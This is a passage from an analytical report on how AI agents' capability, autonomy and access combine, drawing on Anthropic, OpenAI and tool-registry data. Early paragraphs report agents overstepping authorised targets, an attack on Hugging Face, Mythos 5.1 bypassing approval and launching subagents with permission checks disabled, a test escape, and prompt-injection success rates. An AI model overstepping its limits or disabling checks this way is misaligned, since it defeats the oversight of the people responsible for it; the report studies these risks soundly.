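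Some evidence suggests that newer models make fewer harmful errors. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement is large, but the test is OpenAI's own. OpenAI also presents the result as evidence of better alignment, so the cause may be a change in the models' propensity to overstep rather than an increase in skill.

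Anthropic likewise observed fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1 than from earlier models. It credits both better alignment and stronger internal controls on destructive tools. The controls limit access, so the improvement can't all be due to the model.

More capable models don't always behave more safely. Mythos 5.1 scores slightly higher than Opus 5 on Anthropic's capability index, though the gap is well within the margin of error. It also showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall and was a little more willing to bypass human approval. More capable models aren't always harder to hijack, either. In the prompt injection test, the attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 but only 19% against Sonnet 5, which belongs to Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line of models.

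Skill can make an accident worse, because an agent that is good at overcoming obstacles may also overcome the ones meant to contain its mistakes. Through monitoring, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (further agents that work for it) with their permission checks disabled. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. A weaker model might have failed to get round the checks and stopped there.

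The asymmetry also has a limit, because destruction is easy only when the target is already accessible. SMARS had a direct connection to the market, and Replit's agent could write to the live database. Breaking into a protected system is difficult, as the Firefox test shows. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 started with the same known crashes, but Mythos turned them into working exploits nearly twice as often. An attacker who has to get past a defence therefore gains a lot from a better model.

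## Do efficacy and autonomy vary separately?

Efficacy might depend on autonomy as well as on model capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an agent that recommends trades with one that executes them, and the two differ in both efficacy and autonomy. If efficacy and autonomy always rose together, an assessor who knew an agent's autonomy would learn little from its efficacy score.

In trading, for example, efficacy can vary separately from autonomy if efficacy means access. An adviser without market access can answer one question at a time, or watch prices all night, decide what to investigate and send alerts that nobody requested. An agent with market access may need approval for every order or for none. The published definitions partly obscure this independence.

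### Where the definitions overlap

An environment is mediated if the agent can affect the outside world only through people. Calling an environment mediated comes close to describing the agent's autonomy, because both depend on whether a person stands between the agent and the result.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses with one that treats patients through connected devices. An AI between these two might be connected to a drug pump but able to start it only after a doctor presses a button. By their wording, this AI's environment is mediated, like the diagnostic AI's, because any effect requires the doctor's decision. But the diagnostic AI lacks access to the pump, while this one has access and is limited in its autonomy, because it isn't permitted to use the pump alone. If the hospital stopped requiring the button press, the AI's efficacy score could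 rise by a level even though its connection to the pump hadn't changed.

The autonomy scale also overlaps with access, because its lower levels depend partly on how many tasks a system automates. An agent needs tools to do tasks, so removing some of its tools could lower its autonomy score even if nobody supervised it more closely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a philosophical tradition that connects autonomy with the range of actions open to an agent, which would make access part of autonomy. They instead define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction.

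They assume in one of their recommendations that efficacy and autonomy can vary separately. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's efficacy is "wholly contained" and its capabilities are limited and well aligned. This exception would never apply if a fully autonomous agent always had high efficacy.

### One coding agent in four configurations

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of an online shop. It works either on a test copy, which the engineers can reset, or on the live system that customers use. In each case an engineer approves every action or none. The model and its tools are the same throughout, and the agent can make substantial changes to several parts of the software, which counts as intermediate impact. Its scores on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales would be roughly these:

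| | Engineer approves every action | Nobody approves actions |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | A.2, E.2 | A.4, E.2 |
| Live system | A.2, E.3 or E.4 | A.4, E.4 |

The live agent with approval has the most disputable efficacy score. If the engineer's approval makes the environment mediated, the agent scores E.3, and autonomy and efficacy correlate at 0.30 across the four cells. Otherwise, it scores E.4 and the correlation is zero. The correlation depends entirely on how the approval step is classified, because the agent can reach the same system either way.

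The E.4 rating for the live agent without approval is also debatable, because it treats a live digital system as a physical environment when there is no digital column. The E.2 rating for the agent on the test copy assumes that it can't get out, but OpenAI's agents got out of a test in July 2026.

The autonomy scores are also less certain than they look. A.2 fits an engineer who must stay engaged and be ready to take over, but A.3 might fit better if the agent plans the whole job and asks only for a yes or no. A.4 assumes that someone would intervene if the agent behaved strangely. If nobody is watching, A.5 would be more accurate.

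If efficacy means expected impact, autonomy affects it directly. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a month, one in 200 is harmful, and the engineer catches 80% of the harmful ones when approval is required. On the live system, about five harmful actions a month go through if the agent acts without approval, and about one does if it needs approval. On the test copy, no customer suffers either way. Autonomy and access therefore interact, because approval makes a difference only when the agent has access to something that matters.

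Approving actions at a minute each would also take the engineer nearly 17 hours a month, and they might start approving actions without reading them. Feng and colleagues raise this rubber-stamping problem and ask how designers can keep users engaged. If the engineer catches none of the five harmful actions, the agent would still be classed as having low autonomy but would have the same expected impact as an unsupervised one.

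Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate settings for autonomy and access. According to Staufer and colleagues, it asks permission by default before it edits files or runs commands, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also confine its commands to a sandbox, which isolates them from other files and the network. The agent asks for permission less often inside the sandbox, so it has more autonomy but less access.

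Feng and colleagues also think that a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. If every developer followed this advice, autonomy and access would be negatively correlated among deployed agents. But that correlation would come from the developers' caution, and any developer could still give an agent a lot of autonomy and a lot of access.

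### Can developers choose an agent's autonomy?

To show that autonomy can be a design decision, Feng and colleagues describe one agent with a frontier model and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. Its user wants to understand the effect of generative AI on the American economy, and the agent could handle the request at any of five levels:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
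|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something such as a password or a final approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

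They also describe an opposite case, an agent with many tools that often asks its user for feedback. It has more access than their unsupervised calculator agent but less autonomy. Both agents are sketches of possible designs, so they can show that someone could vary autonomy separately, but not that developers usually do.

Access isn't perfectly constant in the five-level example either. At levels 2 to 4 the agent can ask its user for help with a paywall or a login, while at level 5 it has to find another way or do without. A supervised agent can therefore have more access than an unsupervised one.

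Autonomy may also matter less to expected impact than the levels suggest. Some companies' safety policies test whether an AI can earn money on its own. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that passes such a test and a level 4 agent that fails only because it needs a user's approval. If the user would simply click "approve", the two agents pose similar risks.

Their proposed method for measuring autonomy would partly measure capability, which their definition excludes. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks without help and rates it level 5 if it reaches a required success rate. Otherwise the evaluator gradually adds user involvement until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. A better model would need less help and get a higher level, even if its developer had changed nothing about when it consults the user. Recording how often a deployed agent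 has to wait for a person would be closer to what they mean by autonomy.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by performance, generality and autonomy. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, greater capability makes new ways for people and AI to work together possible, up to full autonomy, but doesn't determine which one people choose. A developer could let a strong model work alone or keep it as an assistant, but would have fewer sensible options with a weak one.

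Autonomy and capability can correlate strongly even if capability only sets an upper limit on autonomy. Suppose capability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer picks a level of autonomy at random between 0 and its model's capability. The two would correlate at about 0.65, even though every developer with a capable model was free to choose low autonomy.

However, this limit is a matter of good sense, and developers can ignore it. Feng and colleagues point out that a fairly weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, and someone could also leave a weak agent alone with a hard task. The claim that capability unlocks autonomy is therefore most plausible when it refers to the autonomy an agent can handle well. If efficacy means expected impact, the claim implies that a better model may increase it both by using its access more skilfully and by leading its owner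 to believe that it needs less supervision.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic has the largest published dataset on how risk and autonomy combine in deployed agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who use Claude through the company's public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

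Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores. They printed the following ten clusters as examples of high risk or high autonomy:

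| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that leaks access keys in ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
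| Testing security by stealing credentials and gaining privileges | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watching email for urgent business messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring whether systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Agents that monitored systems worked almost alone and posed little risk, while agents that moved reactive chemicals followed instructions closely but posed much more. The full set of clusters had a similar spread. Most actions were low-risk, but their autonomy scores varied widely. Making restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4, for example, and sorting customer service requests scored above 6. Only a few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy.

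Even if few clusters are high on both risk and autonomy, the two aren't necessarily negatively correlated. If 10% of clusters were high on risk, 30% were high on autonomy, and the two scores were unrelated, you would expect only 3% to be high on both.

The risk and autonomy scores of the ten printed clusters correlate at −0.47, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off because Anthropic chose the clusters for being extreme on one score or the other, and this kind of selection creates a negative correlation by itself. If 100 clusters had unrelated scores that followed a bell curve, picking the five highest on each score would typically give ten clusters with a correlation of around −0.65, because those with extreme risk would mostly have average autonomy and vice versa. The published figure also depends heavily on one cluster, hidden code that leaks access keys, which may well come from a security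 test. Without it, the correlation is −0.86.

These data also fall short of proving that efficacy and autonomy are independent because they measure risk, which is not the same as efficacy. Reading medical records changes nothing in the hospital, so it would rank near the bottom of the efficacy matrix, but it has the third-highest risk score in the table because a leak could harm patients. Trading cryptocurrency moves money directly, yet its risk score is only 2.2. Risk here is closer to expected impact than to access, and it covers only harmful impact.

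Claude also gave both ratings, using the same context and its own judgement instead of fixed criteria. If it considered an action safer because a person had approved it, the risk score would partly reflect autonomy, and the two scores would look more closely related than they are. Using a separate rater for each score, without showing either rater the evidence for the other score, would reduce this problem.

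Some of the actions may have been simulated. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspected that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. It also expected the riskiest clusters to include many evaluations. An agent in a test can have high autonomy and appear to do something dangerous without having access to anything that matters.

Claude judged each call in isolation, although an agent's impact often comes from a series of calls. For example, twenty steps that each look harmless might together transfer a large sum of money. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so an agent that edits a thousand files counts a thousand times as much as one that makes a single payment. Finally, the researchers left out clusters with too few calls or customers, which would tend to remove unusual deployments, including any rare agent with a lot of both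 autonomy and power.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, for 80% of the calls, and some human involvement in 73%. The last figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a person in the loop when there was none, but customers may also have reviewed some actions later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

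### How autonomy changed with better models

Anthropic's data on Claude Code include whole sessions, so they are better suited to measuring how long an agent works alone. The researchers measured the length of a turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

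This growth was smooth across the releases of new models. Anthropic would have expected a jump with each release if capability alone determined autonomy, so Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A better model may finish the same work faster, which shortens turns and could hide part of the effect of capability. Users may also need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would spread a jump over time. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so the mix of users probably affects this measure a lot.

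People who had used the tool for fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This supports the idea that autonomy depends partly on the user. However, people who reached 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they reached that number later, when newer models were available.

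Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising Claude as it works. An assessor who counted only approvals would conclude that these users had given up control, though some were probably watching closely.

Efficacy and autonomy rose together in one comparison. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The model, the product and the users' skill could all have changed over those months, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

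People also supervised agents less on harder work. In the programming interface data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks, and experienced users may bring more of the complex ones. If efficacy means expected impact, this is a reason to expect some positive correlation between efficacy and autonomy, because finding a security flaw can have much larger consequences than editing a line of code.

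In Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Stopping to ask reduced its autonomy in practice, even where the user had allowed it to continue.

Access can also affect autonomy. Claude classified 12% of its stops as requests for missing credentials, tokens or other access, and 11% as requests for approval or confirmation. If the agent had the missing access from the start, it would have one less reason to stop and would work alone for longer, even under the same approval rules. The effect is probably modest, because most stops were for other reasons, such as offering the user a choice between approaches.

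Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compared METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless. The conclusion fits Morris and colleagues' view that capability makes autonomy possible without determining it, but the comparison is only weak support.

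### Thirty products

Anthropic's tool call data come from a single developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 products from many developers, as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues assigned each product a range on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. They used public documents and replies from developers, and did not run experimental tests.

Chat agents mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents, which companies build for tasks such as updating customer records, were at levels 1 to 2 during design and levels 3 to 5 once deployed. A deployed agent may start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes. People still influence what it does, but they make most of their decisions in advance.

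The index doesn't score access, so nobody can calculate its correlation with autonomy directly. Browser agents look like evidence that the two rise together, since they can click, type and navigate on the open web and users have little opportunity to intervene. Enterprise agents point the other way, because they tend to have narrower action spaces and can still reach level 5. Some individual products show the same mixture:

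| Product | Autonomy | What it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 4–5 | Websites, through a browser |
| HubSpot Breeze | Up to 5 once deployed | Mostly a company's internal databases and tools |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | Websites, and a terminal with limited network access |
| Claude Code | 1–4 | Files, terminal commands and connected software |

An agent's access and autonomy can vary separately. Comet and Breeze can both reach the highest level of autonomy, but Comet can act on websites anywhere, while Breeze acts mainly inside one company. Comet and ChatGPT Agent can both act on websites, but ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive steps such as paying, while Comet carries on once the user has started it.

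Breeze has a narrower action space than Comet, but its expected impact isn't necessarily smaller, because mistakes in a company's customer database could do more harm than mistakes on a shopping site.

Within a product, developers often require approval for the actions with the largest consequences. Several browser agents ask before logging in or paying, and some coding agents ask before editing files or running commands. This makes autonomy lower for actions that could have larger effects, so an assessor comparing actions within one product could find a negative correlation between efficacy and autonomy. The correlation across products could still be positive if developers who offer more powerful tools also tend to require less approval overall.

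Staufer and colleagues' selection criteria limit what we can learn from the index about the overall correlation. Every product had to have at least intermediate autonomy, write access to a computer and the ability to handle a range of tasks. This excluded ordinary chatbots, which have little access and little autonomy and would probably make the correlation more positive. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, where narrow access might be common at every level of autonomy.

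The autonomy ranges also leave out a good deal of variation. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code count as chat agents, but both can reach level 4, above the usual range for that category. Among browser agents, Staufer and colleagues name only Comet and Browser Use as giving the user no way to get involved while the agent is working.

The index is more informative about whether autonomy follows from capability. Almost all 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers run their own. Nine of the enterprise products let customers choose between models from different providers. The products range from level 1 to level 5 in autonomy but use so few model families that the choice of family can't explain most of the differences. But each family includes stronger and weaker models, so two products built on GPT may still differ in capability.

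Comparing settings within one product avoids much of this problem. Staufer and colleagues rate Claude Code's autonomy as close to an ordinary chatbot's when it is only planning, and as up to level 4 when the user turns on automatic approval. The user can keep the same model in both settings, but planning and acting involve different actions. The cleanest comparison is therefore between manual and automatic approval on the same work, where the model and tools stay the same and only the need for a person's permission changes.

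## Do more general agents have more impact?

An agent with a narrow range of tasks can have more impact than a more general one. A self-driving car does only one kind of task, but it can kill someone. A chat model without tools can discuss tax law, poetry and plumbing, but it can affect the outside world only through the people who read its answers. This is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo above ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy and below it on generality.

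The comparison is less clear if we count every copy of each system. A chat model may have hundreds of millions of readers, and small effects on all of them could add up to more than the effects of a fleet of cars. Stein also points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one popular model could affect every agent built on it. People find more uses for a broad model than for a narrow one, so generality probably raises a model's total impact, but not necessarily the impact of each agent built on it.

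### Tools that widen both

Suppose a travel assistant can only look up flights through an airline's data feed. It does one job and changes nothing. If the customer lets it book through the same feed, it can spend money, but it still deals only with flights. With a web browser, it could also dispute a parking fine and send money from any account where the customer is logged in. The browser adds new tasks and new things the agent can change at the same time, which is a reason to expect generality and efficacy to rise together.

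Other tools widen only one of the two. Stein gives these examples:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency |
| General | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

Internet search helps an agent with almost any subject without letting it change anything. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency lets an agent move money but doesn't help it with other tasks. If efficacy means access, a deployer can raise generality or efficacy separately by choosing the right tools.

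The word "general" has two meanings here. Stein calls a tool general if it gives an agent access to an unconstrained environment, such as the whole web, and counts this as one way to enlarge the agent's action space, so breadth is part of access. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a property of the agent, so it depends on the model's capability as well as the tools. A weak model with a browser has broad access but may still be a narrow agent, because it fails at most of what the browser makes possible. A strong model with fifty narrow tools could be a fairly general agent.

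### A count of 177,436 tools

Stein's study, published in March 2026, measures how breadth and the power to act combine in practice. It covers 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to data and software. Developers package the tools in "servers", small programs that usually hold several related tools, such as one for reading files and another for editing them. Stein found 73,338 possible servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools.

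Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools as perception, reasoning or action, and the servers as narrow or general. Human experts who labelled samples agreed with Claude on 81% of the tool labels but only 72% of the server labels, which is a weak result for a choice between two labels.

Stein ties three properties of an agent to different parts of the system. Autonomy depends on configuration, such as whether a coding agent has to ask before each step. Goal complexity depends mainly on the underlying model and its memory, including how much text the model can take in at once. The tools define the action space, which is the set of actions the agent can take. If this is right, a deployer can change an agent's access to tools without changing its autonomy or its ability to handle complex goals.

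The division isn't perfect, because Stein's category of reasoning tools includes planning and memory tools, which could help an agent handle more complex goals. But reasoning tools made up only about 3% of downloads, so the overlap is probably small.

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads of the 3,854 servers that appeared in two large software registries. By this measure, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% overall and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Stein attributes the growth mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

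General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved action. Over the whole period, they made up 45% of downloads and action tools 65%. If all these percentages refer to the same downloads, one can work out the combinations:

| Share of all downloads | Action | Perception or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 43% | 3% |
| Narrow-purpose | 22% | 32% |

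Action tools, which can change something, made up about 41% of narrow-purpose downloads and 94% of general-purpose ones. The correlation between generality and the ability to act is about 0.56, which is fairly good evidence that the two go together among the tools people install. But 22% of all downloads were still for narrow-purpose action tools.

The timing suggests that breadth explains only part of the rise in action tools. The general-purpose share of downloads grew by 9 percentage points, while the action share grew by 38. At the start, only 27% of all downloads were of action tools, so at most 66% of general-purpose downloads could have been of action tools. General-purpose tools must therefore have changed in kind as well as become more popular. A tool for controlling a browser would add a lot to the efficacy of an agent that could already search the web, but much less to its breadth.

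People may also use an agent with general access for only a few kinds of work. Software and other IT tasks accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Microsoft's Playwright, a popular package, lets an agent control a browser, but many of the people who install it are probably programmers testing their own websites.

### The stakes of the work

Stein estimated stakes from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. One of its surveys asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein gave each tool the survey score of the occupation it supports. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems.

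Finance was the main exception, with more action tools than expected given its high stakes. The number of servers that could make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools rose about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in line with everything else.

An occupation's score is a crude guide to what a tool can do. Within high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handled less serious tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions. For general-purpose tools, the score could instead understate the stakes. A browser tool might count as medium-stakes because programmers use it, but an agent could also use it to make a bank transfer. Stein acknowledges that the method can't track what agents do with general-purpose tools. As these tools spread, assessors will therefore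 learn less about the stakes from a list of an agent's tools.

Downloads count installations, so a tool that someone installs and never uses counts as much as one that runs all day. Each installation also counts as one use of every tool in the server, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. Software and IT tools made up about 80% of use in Smithery's separate records, compared with 90% in the download sample, which suggests that the sample leans towards programmers.

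The data leave out all private tools, such as a bank's internal payment tools, and many built-in chatbot connectors and remote servers. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. But the missing tools could also change the percentages, and it's hard to say in which direction.

### Capability rose over the same months

Models improved quickly while people were installing more powerful tools. Over the period of Stein's data, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 136.6, held by OpenAI's o1-mini, to 155.9, held by GPT-5.3 Codex. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in, and a later edition puts GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, a negligible difference here.

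Two things that rise steadily over the same period will correlate whether or not one affects the other, so a correlation between model capability and agents' access doesn't show that better models led people to give agents more access. In Epoch AI's later edition, the record at the end of each month correlates at 0.97 with the number of months since November 2024. It would correlate just as strongly with anything that rose by the same amount each month.

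Better models may well have contributed to the rise in access. Controlling a computer takes many steps, and people have little reason to install a tool for it if their model often fails partway through. But the Model Context Protocol was also new in November 2024. The first popular tools mostly let agents read or reason, and developers added more ways to act later. Some of this growth would probably have happened even if models had stopped improving.

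Capability can also increase access by making tools easier to build. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The method misses AI help that left no label, such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes. Someone still has to install a tool before an agent can use it, but a better coding model can increase the number of tools available to every agent, including those running on weaker models.

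One way to separate these explanations would be to check whether downloads of action tools jumped after each major model release. There is little data for this, because the index reached a new high only nine times in the period, and two of those highs beat the previous one by less than a point. Deployers may also take months to change their agents' permissions.

A better test would compare stronger and weaker models at the same date. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, and they score about 150, 146 and 141 on the index. Their users could choose from the same public tools. If capability leads deployers to grant more access, agents running on GPT-5 should have had more powerful tools than those running on GPT-5 nano. Stein's download figures can't be used to test this because they don't include which model uses each tool.

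Even that comparison could mislead, because customers may choose a small, cheap model for simple jobs that need few tools. A company could avoid the problem by randomly assigning stronger and weaker models to similar customers, telling them how capable their model is, and recording which permissions they grant. Any consistent difference in permissions would then be caused by the model.

### What deployers choose to allow

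As models improve, deployers have reasons both to expand and to restrict their access. A model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful and less risky when given a browser or a company's files. Companies can also make money from wider access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its models for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

However, trust doesn't always rise with capability. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, which the public could already use. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the update wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do.

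A model can also become so skilled that its developer restricts it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with "the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The danger therefore depended on access as well as capability. At first, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, but it planned to include more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

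Two days after that announcement, OpenAI launched Astra with few such limits on ordinary computer work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) calls computer use, in which the model tries to navigate a computer as a person would, one of Astra's hallmark features. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get the model within days. OpenAI therefore gave ordinary customers very general access, letting Astra operate a computer for them, but withheld its most advanced functions in one high-stakes field, cybersecurity.

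OpenAI restricts Astra by using classifiers to catch harmful requests and by training the model to refuse them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training a model to refuse changes its propensity, so Astra is a less clean example of changing access alone than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which share the same weights.

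OpenAI's decisions also depend on who the customer is. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and several national agencies. In November 2026, OpenAI offered a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them with permission. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

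With GPT-6 Cyber, the correlation a researcher finds between capability and access depends on whether they compare customers or models. The few customers who have GPT-6 Cyber get both a stronger cyber model and wider permission to use it, so a researcher comparing customers would probably find a positive correlation. A researcher comparing models could find a negative one, because fewer people can use the stronger model.

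Developers can also restrict capable models before release. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training for its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting them off from the internet. Less capable models outside that training could keep their access.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one such decision can matter. Suppose five models have capability scores from 1 to 5, and deployers give each model an access score equal to its capability, so the correlation between the two is 1. If the developer of the strongest model then cuts its access from 5 to 1, the correlation falls to 0.24, although no model's capability has changed.

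Correlations among deployed agents therefore partly reflect what developers and customers have decided to allow. They can help predict which agents have a lot of access under current policies, but may fail to do so when those policies change. For example, if OpenAI opened Astra's full cyber functions to every customer, the correlation between capability and access could rise even if the model didn't improve.

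## What difference does the answer make to judging an agent's risk?

An assessor who wants a single risk rating has to combine capability with efficacy, which here means access, and every way of combining them depends on an assumption about how they interact. Suppose agent X is a frontier model that can only answer questions about a fixed set of documents, and agent Y is an older model that can pay a company's bills. X scores 5 for capability and 1 for access, and Y scores 2 and 4. The last column shows what happens if X is given Y's access.

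| Rule | X (5, 1) | Y (2, 4) | X with Y's access (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Multiply the scores | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Take the smaller score | 1 | 2 | 4 |

X and Y get the same rating under addition, but Y rates higher under the other two rules. The extra access raises X's rating by half under addition and quadruples it under the other two rules.

If we add the scores, we assume that capability and access don't interact, so three more points of access add 3 to the rating however good the model is. A very capable model with no access would still score 5, one point below Y. Multiplying the scores, as in the product model, or taking the smaller one, as in the bottleneck model, would give it zero.

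The result also depends on what a point represents. If each point represents a tenfold increase in the underlying quantity, the product of the quantities is 10⁵ × 10¹ for X and 10² × 10⁴ for Y, which is a million in both cases. Under the product model, adding the scores then correctly ranks X and Y as equal, while multiplying them wrongly puts Y ahead. Taking the smaller score has a different weakness, because it assumes that the two scales match, so that a model needs a capability of exactly 4 to make full use of an access score of 4.

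Sienicki and Sienicki join several such properties with plus signs in a diagram of how autonomous AI might cause a catastrophe, but warn that the signs don't mean numerical addition. They also point out that people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. A formula that multiplied the other properties by autonomy would rate that system as nearly harmless.

### Counting capability twice

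If efficacy means expected impact, it already includes capability. Suppose one assessor calculates efficacy by multiplying capability by access. Agent X, with capability 5 and access 1, scores 5, and agent Y, with capability 2 and access 4, scores 8. A second assessor assumes that these scores measure only access and multiplies them by capability again. X now scores 25 and Y scores 16, so X ranks above Y instead of below it.

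Double counting also breaks the tie under addition, giving 11 for X and 8 for Y. It makes no difference if both assessors take the smaller score, which is still 1 for X and 2 for Y.

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake by treating efficacy as access and leaving capability out. X then scores 1 and Y scores 4. If the company upgrades Y to the model that X uses, Y still scores 4. Had the assessor multiplied capability by access, the upgrade would have raised Y's rating from 8 to 20.

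Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make both mistakes easy. They describe their efficacy levels as levels of potential impact "and hence associated risk", which suggests that the scores already allow for skill, but they assign the scores mostly by access. Goal complexity and generality also include capability, so an assessor who added up all four scores would count capability at least twice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by reporting the four scores separately. But when each of two agents scores higher on a different dimension, an assessor can't tell from the scores which is riskier without deciding how much each dimension matters.

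### Thresholds for capability

AI developers' safety policies mostly start from what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open new ones.

A developer can apply such a threshold before the model is deployed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, describing what Astra could do with suitable tools and access. That description is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capability. The rating makes sense as a warning about what could happen if someone supplied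 the access, but it doesn't describe the risk of any particular deployment.

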